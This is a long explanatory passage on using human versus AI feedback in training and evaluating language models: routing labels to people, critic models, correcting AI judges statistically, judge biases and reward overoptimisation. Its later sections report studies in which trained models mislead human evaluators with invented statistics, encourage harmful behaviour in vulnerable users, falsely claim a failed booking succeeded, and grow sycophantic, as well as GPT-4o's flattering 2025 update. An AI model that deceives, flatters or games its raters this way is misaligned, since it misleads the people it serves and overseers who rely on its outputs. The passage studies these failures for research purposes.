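Instead of giving every answer both kinds of score, a developer can decide item by item who should judge it. The sensible rule is to pay for a human verdict when the expected improvement is worth more than the extra cost. If $e_{AI}$ and $e_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person get an item wrong, $L$ is the harm a wrong label does, and $c$ is the extra cost of asking a person, the item should go to a person when

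$$L\,(e_{AI}-e_H) > c$$

Suppose a wrong label does $20 of harm and a label from a person costs $2 more than one from the AI. If the AI would be wrong 30% of the time and the person 10%, using the person avoids an average of $4 of harm per label, which justifies the extra $2. If both would be wrong 45% of the time, the developer gets no benefit from the extra spending. A developer who always sends people the items on which the AI is least certain may therefore spend much of the budget on questions that people can't answer reliably either.

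*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this rule to the data used for reward models. The researchers collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs of answers, then trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with any mixture of the two. Reward models trained on the mixtures it selected scored 7–13% better on a standard test than those trained on human or AI labels alone. Prompts of moderate complexity, or with moderate safety concerns, gained most from human labels, which fits the argument above.

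In *RLTHF*, AI labels fell short of human ones on dialogue. The researchers then used a reward model, trained on the AI's labels for the whole dataset, to flag the labels most likely to be wrong, and had people correct those. They report matching the results of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. So AI labels that are inadequate on their own can still save most of the human labelling work, provided the developer can find the bad ones.

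It is hard to tell which items need a human rating. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, used the AI's rating when the AI was confident and people's ratings when it was not. This was more accurate than either source alone. But under this rule, people never see the cases in which the AI is confidently wrong. Developers can guard against this by also having people rate a random sample of the items on which the AI is confident.

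### AI critics that help raters find faults

A person can get help from a machine and still make the final decision. In June 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. For the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had just found it, which gave OpenAI a known answer to compare other models' critiques with. OpenAI then applied RLHF to raters' rankings of competing critiques to make CriticGPT a tool for improving RLHF itself.

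Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on errors that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's output. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, but it sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, so even in 2024 the person helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

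The successor is a code reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) explains that OpenAI accepted missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop reading a tool's comments if it often wastes their time. Engineers at OpenAI changed their code in response to about half of the reviewer's comments.

The way a critic presents its findings matters as well. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, people relied too heavily on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. If raters simply copy the AI's verdict, their ratings stop being an independent check on it, and a developer who counts them as human judgments will overestimate how much evidence there is. (Debate extends the idea of a critic by having a second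 AI argue back.)

AI can also help raters explain their choices. Someone who picks one of two films may have liked its plot, mood or lead actor, and an ordinary reward model can't distinguish these reasons. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list possible reasons for choices and reduce them to about ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth. After each choice, people saw what the system had inferred about them and could change or remove it. The reward model then fitted their choices while staying close to this feedback. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 participants) and films (449 participants), the corrections improved predictions of people's other choices. Raters usually correct a model's answers, but having them correct what it infers about their preferences may get more information from each person than another vote would.

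### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

In assessment, human ratings offer a simple way to remove an AI judge's bias from an overall result. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks A 61% of the time. On 400 other prompts, both people and the judge choose. People pick A 55% of the time, the judge again picks it 61% of the time, and the two disagree on 20% of the prompts. The judge overstates A's success by 6 points on these 400, so the natural correction is to subtract 6 points from its result on the 10,000, which gives an estimate of 55%.

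Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With $\hat p$ for the judge's result on the large set, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ for the judge's and the person's verdicts on prompt $j$ of the $m$ prompts that both saw (1 for A, 0 for B), the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this is unbiased at any sample size, so it is right on average however biased the judge may be. The paper also gives its variance. If $n$ is the size of the large set, $p$ and $\theta$ are the true rates at which the judge and people prefer A, and $d$ is how often they disagree, the formula becomes

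$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-(p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

In the example, the first term is $0.61\times0.39/10{,}000$, or 0.000024, and the second is $(0.20-0.06^2)/400$, or 0.000491. The square root of their sum is the standard error, 2.27 percentage points. With the 400 human labels alone, the variance would be $0.55\times0.45/400$, which gives a standard error of 2.49 points. Matching the corrected estimate's precision with human labels alone would take about 480 of them, so the 10,000 judge verdicts add as much precision as about 80 more human labels.

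That is a small return, and it comes from trusting the judge too much. A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_m)$$

$\bar Y$ is people's result on the 400 prompts, and $\hat p_m$ is the judge's result on the same prompts. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues and this tuning step to their follow-up a year later. The best weight in the example is about 0.58, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 600 human labels alone. The estimate is still 55%, because the judge's result was 61% on both sets of prompts. If the judge's result on the 400 had been 63%, that would suggest that those prompts happened to favour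 A, and the weighted estimate would drop to 53.8%.

The benefit depends heavily on how often the judge and people disagree. Keeping everything else in the example the same gives:

| Disagreement | What 400 human labels are worth with full weight | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 935 | 1,046 |
| 20% | 481 | 607 |
| 30% | 324 | 468 |

At 30% disagreement, giving the judge full weight is worse than ignoring it. More machine verdicts can't make up for a poor judge. At 20% disagreement, even an unlimited number would make the 400 human labels worth only about 620. A developer at that point should pay for more human labels or find a better judge.

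*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the method by ranking models when correct answers were known for only 5% of the items. The rankings correlated with the true order at 0.77 on GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, and 0.79 on Omni-MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems. These results are useful given so few labels, but the uncertainty was large, with a range of 0.45 to 0.89 for GPQA.

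The correction also fails if the prompts people label aren't representative. Suppose all 400 labelled prompts concern coding, where the judge overstates A by 6 points, but the 10,000 are split evenly between coding and writing, where it overstates A by 14. The average error on the large set is then 10 points, so the correct figure is 51%, but the method reports 55%. Labelling more coding prompts would make the estimate more precise without removing the 4-point error.

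Routing creates this problem by design, because it sends people the items that the judge is likely to get wrong. If the developer records the probability of choosing each item, weighting can correct the imbalance, much as Agent Arena's weights do for models that appear more often. A site that pairs models according to earlier votes has a similar problem. Most work on the method assumes that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to rankings where it does.

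Human mistakes matter too, because the method treats people's verdicts as correct. If people pick the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, a true rate of 56.25% is measured as 55%, which is a fairly harmless error. But if they favor a confident tone and model A's answers sound more confident, their 55% could be well above what a careful expert would report. The correction would then reproduce their bias, even if the automated judge had been right before it was applied.

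Correcting an average also doesn't make the judge safe to train against. Subtracting 6 points from its overall result doesn't show which verdicts were mistaken, so training can still reinforce the answers that the judge overrates. As the trained model produces more of these answers, the judge's average error changes, and the developer needs new human labels to measure it.

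## Whether automated graders agree with people

How much a small sample of human ratings can correct an AI judge depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Researchers usually measure disagreement by having both assess the same answers. But people also disagree with one another, so a judge's 66% agreement with raters means little unless we also know how often two raters agree.

### What an agreement rate can show

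Suppose one answer in every pair really is better, two raters are equally accurate, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability $a$, their rate of agreement $p$ is

$$p = a^2+(1-a)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2p-1}}{2}$$

If they agree on 70% of pairs, each is right about 82% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match one rater only 82% of the time, because the rater is wrong on the rest. A judge that is right with probability $j$ matches a rater at the rate

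$$m = ja+(1-j)(1-a)$$

If the judge matches a rater 66% of the time, it is right about 75% of the time. A 4-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to a gap of about 6 points in accuracy.

Both assumptions can fail. Raters who share a bias agree more often without being more accurate, and some questions, such as which of two poems is better, may have no right answer. The formulas can still help us interpret published figures, as long as we treat the results as rough estimates.

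### Judges and experts on the same work

MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, helped establish AI judges as a substitute for human raters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

Professional work is harder to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and professionals, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another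 70.8% of the time.

These figures give partial credit for ties. A verdict counts as 1 if it favors the model's work, 0 if it favors the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. OpenAI also left out 12 tasks that the automated grader couldn't assess reliably, in some cases because the grader had no internet access. The company still recommends expert comparison.

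People and AI judges both do better on narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 responses for a specific rubric violation, and an AI judge agreed with them nearly as often as they agreed with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and GPT-5.5 even agreed with a typical expert more often than another expert did.

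| Study | Judge–human agreement | Human–human agreement | Judge's implied accuracy | One person's implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80–85% | 81–82% | 88–94% | 89–90% |
| GDPval | 65.7% | 70.8% | 74% | 82% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% | 92% | 94% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% | 58% | 95% | 70% |

The last two columns use the formulas above. The 95% in the bottom row is based on only ten pairs of reports. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement is 54% to 80%, and if agreement were 54%, the judge's accuracy would be 60%.

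As with Arena's votes, agreement is higher when the two answers differ widely in quality. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weaker models. The same automated judge may therefore agree with people less often on today's closely matched models than it did on the models of 2023.

### Comparing a judge fairly with a person

Many studies measure how well an automated judge agrees with a combined human verdict, such as the median of several ratings, and compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this favours the judge, because combining ratings removes some of their noise. If three raters are each right 82% of the time, their majority verdict is right 91% of the time. A judge as accurate as one rater would match that majority 76% of the time, while two raters would match each other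 only 70% of the time, so the judge would wrongly seem 6 points better than a person.

A fair test of an automated grader also scores each person against the combined verdict of the other raters. He and colleagues applied this test to three existing sets of ratings from software engineering. In one, six volunteers had rated 400 commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to code, and the researchers compared each volunteer with the median of the other five. In all three sets, the best automated judge from the original study fell below the human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better.

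Choosing items because people disagreed about them automatically lowers the human score, which may explain why some automated judges appeared to beat people on the most disputed items. When He and colleagues gave a human rater the judge's role on disputed code summaries, that person also seemed to beat the other raters. Disagreement is common. When six volunteers scored how well a message described the change, they all gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases.

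AI judges can still do well in a fairer comparison. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with each of five experts as well as with the experts' combined verdict. Kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 between the judges and individual experts, and from 0.62 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. The criteria were fairly well defined, which probably helped.

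Correlations can mislead in another way. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated with people's scores more strongly than people's did with each other. But the judge had rated the best models too high and the worst too low, and this exaggerated spread strengthened the correlation. If people give three models 6, 6.5 and 7 out of 10 and a judge gives them 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect, though the judge has made the differences six times as large. (The same caution applies to *InsightPro* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra's correlation with experts on research ideas was 0.59, against 0.57 between experts.)

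### Position, length and style

An overall agreement rate can hide consistent biases in an automated grader. To test for position bias, researchers show the grader the same two answers in both orders and see whether its choice changes. To test for length and style biases, they vary an answer's wording or formatting while keeping its content as similar as possible.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured position, style and length bias in five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, with 0 meaning no bias. Position bias was at most 0.04. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and the judges mostly preferred text with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain prose. The Llama and Gemini judges favoured longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral on length. All five could usually tell when an answer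 was shorter because it had been cut off partway, and chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

Corrections help some judges considerably. The best combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference verdicts by 11.5 percentage points. With similar corrections, the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement, slightly above Claude's 69.5%. These are older models, but Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google still warns in its October guidance of judges that favour long answers, change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes, and give too much weight to grammar and formatting.

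Two automated judges can agree with people equally often and still favour different models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all except Skywork. It recommends choosing a judge by its biases as well as its agreement with people. For example, a bias towards long answers may do little harm when all the answers are about the same length, but it could decide a comparison between a wordy model and a concise one.

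### Do judges favour their own answers?

Judges may also prefer text they wrote themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own writing from that of people and other models. Training a model to recognise its own text better also made it favour that text more. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used expert ratings to account for quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of related models.

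In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. For instance, if people chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%.

Some of that difference may be deserved, because a model may see merits that voters miss. Researchers tested seven families of models on mathematics, facts and code, where they could check the answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly because those answers were better. But when a strong model's own answer was worse, it was more likely than a weak model to prefer it anyway. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this problem. A strong judge's self-preference is therefore most harmful on questions it can't answer correctly, which are also where an independent check would be most useful.

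To measure how much AI judges favor their own answers, Yang and colleagues had two other AI models score answers from 20 models and kept only pairs with nearly equal scores. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer, then subtracted a baseline, measured on comparisons without its answers, to remove the effect of its general style preferences. Even with these controls, more capable models often showed more bias. Asking judges to compare one aspect at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, cut the bias by 31.5% on average. However, the method relies on AI models to decide which answers are equally good, and their decisions matched those of human experts 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

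The choice of measure can even reverse the result. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had AI models judge one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, and the two GPT judges did so most. One of them, Terra, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its rivals' answers. But on a scale from 0 to 5, it scored its own answer 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, so it would appear harsh on itself if only raw scores were compared. Its scores were low because it marked all answers strictly, and it marked its rivals' answers more strictly than its own.

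Other studies find little or no self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges. Three scored their own text significantly higher, and two scored it significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between the texts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also controlled for quality and found no significant self-preference in any of three model families. Some judges do seem to prefer their own text, but simply counting how often a model picks its own text can greatly exaggerate the preference.

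### Code that passes tests but fails review

The result of a mechanical check does not depend on who wrote the work, but people may still reject work that passes. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with tests that a correct fix should pass. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review fixes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The maintainers reviewed 265 fixes that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each one.

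They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. Because even a good fix has a substantial chance of rejection, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the tests. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

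Maintainers rejected some fixes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards, which the tests weren't meant to measure. They rejected others because the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed a real failure. Approval also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores across the models, but this evidence was weak, and the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

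The study doesn't show that AI models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do much better.

Good work can also fail tests. Maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems and would have accepted a fix for only one of those problems. The rate may be higher elsewhere, since people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, and another correct solution may work differently.

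An automated grader can come closer to a user's experience by using the product it grades. In November 2026, Arena described "Interaction-as-a-Judge", in which an AI agent operates an application to assess it. Reinforcement learning on scores from this method raised a model's Arena rating by 50 points, equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons with the earlier version.

### When agreeing with people is a mistake

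Most of these comparisons treat human judgments as the standard, which is risky when the question is whether a claim is true. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters perceived fewer factual errors in answers that sounded more assertive. This fits LMSYS's view that Arena's voters often overlook such errors.

Arena measured the difference between popularity and accuracy when it launched its factual leaderboard in July 2026. From about 170,000 contests between models, it extracted more than 2 million claims that could be checked online. AI agents searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena adjusted their estimates using claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability won the factual contest. If only one answer made checkable claims, it tied if they were generally true and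 lost if they were generally false, so an answer without checkable claims never lost.

About 87% of claims in ordinary chat were true. Models that did well in votes were only slightly more accurate than others. When Arena gave accuracy more weight in the ranking, the scores of most top-voted models fell. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level.

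This doesn't prove that voters missed the errors. They might have noticed a small one and still preferred the more helpful answer, and a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but is useless. But Arena also notes that a long, fact-filled answer can seem thorough and win votes while introducing mistakes, which fits the finding about assertive answers. The truth estimates also come from an automated grader, so they could repeat errors common on the web.

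An automated judge can agree with voters less often because it is more accurate than they are. Suppose voters prefer an answer with an undetected error in 20% of comparisons and choose correctly in the rest. A judge that is always right would agree with them only 80% of the time, and would look worse than a judge that copies their votes, which would agree 100% of the time but be right only 80% of the time. Developers should test judges against verified answers on questions of fact, and keep users' votes for matters such as tone, where the goal is to measure preference.

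### Which measures predict a better trained model

A developer choosing a reward model mostly wants to know how good the language model trained with it will be. The reward model's agreement with people is useful for this only if it predicts the trained model's quality. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does and published the resulting benchmark as Preference Proxy Evaluations.

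The researchers used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the answer that a reward model ranked highest with another of the 16, chosen at random from that reward model's ranking. They trained the copies on these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers instead of scoring new attempts. Arena's visitors then cast 12,190 blind votes on the trained copies and a few unaltered models.

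The best copy scored 1,216 points, the untrained original scored 1,178, and the worst copy scored 1,172. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The largest, Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

The best predictor of a copy's score was how often its reward model picked the answer that people had preferred in individual comparisons. The reward model's ability to rank 20 existing language models in the same order as Arena's voters hardly mattered. The likely reason is that individual mistakes cancel out in a ranking but not in training. As a judge, GPT-4o predicted only 68% of individual votes, yet its ranking of the 20 models correlated at 0.96 with the voters' ranking. A high correlation like AutoEval's is therefore good evidence that a grader can rank models, but weak evidence that it is suitable for training.

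A reward model's results in its weakest categories were also more informative than its average. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. On this evidence, a developer should prefer a reward model that is right 68% of the time in every category to one that is right 75% of the time in most categories but only 55% in mathematics.

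The researchers also tested whether reward models could identify correct answers to problems with known solutions. Accuracy on this test predicted the final scores less well than agreement with human votes did, unsurprisingly, since votes also determined those scores. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the human-vote measures became slightly less predictive, while the correctness measures remained as predictive as before. Correctness may therefore be the safer guide for a developer who cares more about substance than popularity.

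These results are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. The reported correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the final scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and it is probably an overestimate, because the researchers compared many measures before identifying the best. DPO also gives a model less opportunity to exploit a reward model than reinforcement learning does, because its training answers are fixed in advance. For methods with a greater risk of exploitation, Frick and colleagues suggest also testing how well a reward model picks the best answer as the number of candidates grows, up to 32. On one set of coding problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number grew, because a larger selection was more likely to include a wrong answer that they overrated.

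## How human ratings are gamed, and the remedies

Training can exploit both flaws in a reward model and weaknesses in the people whose choices it learned from. Raters favor better answers, but they can also favor longer answers, neater formatting, flattery and convincing mistakes, which may be much easier for a model to produce.

### How small preferences grow in training

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the winning and losing answers in about 50,000 Arena votes. Winners averaged 192 words and losers 160. About 39% of winners and 32% of losers contained a list, while 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers contained bold text. Voters weren't necessarily wrong to prefer these answers, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

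A reward model can learn to favour formatting itself from a small amount of data. Zhang and colleagues started with a set of comparisons from which they had removed all bold text, then added a few in which the bold answer always won. These made up only 0.7% of the data, but they raised the rate at which the reward model preferred a bold answer to an otherwise identical one from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained with such reward models then used more bold text and lists.

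Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, can grow in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers. In a simple case, every agreeing answer earns $\Delta$ more reward than every answer that corrects the user. The best possible model under the RLHF objective then agrees with probability

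$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty for drifting from the original model. If $\Delta$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, agreement rises from 30% to 76%. If corrections earn the extra 0.2 instead, it falls to about 5%. RLHF can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. A model that is sure of its facts is also less affected: if it agrees only 1% of the time at first, training raises that to 7%.

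Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. They had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

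Raters may reward an answer that agrees with a mistaken belief in the prompt because agreement seems supportive or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as Arena's voters and ChatGPT's users do. If they are right, the people who know best whether an answer suits them are also the most likely to share the prompt's mistake.

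Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from freshly pretrained to fully trained. Even the pretrained versions shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted more when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version gave in to this objection more often than the pretrained model it came from.

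Some models had already become sycophantic from imitating example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced sycophancy in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in OLMo 2. Better ratings could therefore help, but they wouldn't remove sycophancy learned earlier.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can train against a reward model before its true quality suffers. This would have taken a very large number of human ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained language models against the smaller reward models and measured the results with the gold model.

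The smaller models' scores kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula closely:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in true quality, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant $a$ reflects the early improvement, and $b$ reflects how quickly the reward model's flaws spoil it. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, and setting $R$ to zero gives the point at which all the improvement has gone:

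$$a-b-b\ln d=0 \;\Rightarrow\; d_{\mathrm{peak}}=e^{a/b-1}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{zero}}=e^{a/b}$$

With illustrative values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the curve looks like this:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True gain $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

Small changes in word probabilities can add up to a KL divergence of 20. A 210-word answer reaches that value if each word has become about 10% more likely than before. On this curve, training to $d=8$ produces a worse model than stopping at $d=4.5$, even though the reward model gives it a higher score.

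Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in RLHF, didn't improve the gold score at any distance. It worked much like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

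These experiments measure only one way ratings can fail. The gold model is right by definition, so the decline comes entirely from the smaller reward models failing to predict its scores. When people give the ratings, the model can also learn to produce bad answers that the raters approve of.

### Convincing but wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using tasks for which they knew the correct results. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

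| Task and training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

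Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators chose between two answers and ended up doing worse than chance.

The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, its arguments were consistent and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations. The programming model's code became harder to follow, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, and faulty programs often passed them all.

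When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the training score rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming result is also weaker evidence against human ratings than the reading results are. The training score for programming came from two simple tests that the researchers chose to imitate how people check code, so the result is equally evidence against weak tests.

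### Training on users' reactions

Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's questions. Developers can also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from a product's users, which cost nothing to collect and reflect what users like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from users simulated by other AI models. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, when the user wanted it to. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error.

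In one version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and behaved normally with everyone else.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but it also taught the model a subtler trick in the booking task, where it stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip.

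Williams and colleagues built the vulnerability into their simulated users, so their experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. It does indicate what training could do if even a few exist and the model can identify them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports similar targeting in its own experiments and contrasts this with training in which the model can't tell which users want validation. In theory, such a model learns from the average user, so people who want an honest opinion may also get too much validation.

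### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

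OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

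OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision. On the night of Sunday 27 April it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem. It measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had much in common with the reward that OpenAI had just added. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. The testers were also giving a human judgment, but they were spending far longer with the model and looking for faults. (OpenAI published no figures on how much each change contributed, so the clicks may not have been the main cause.)

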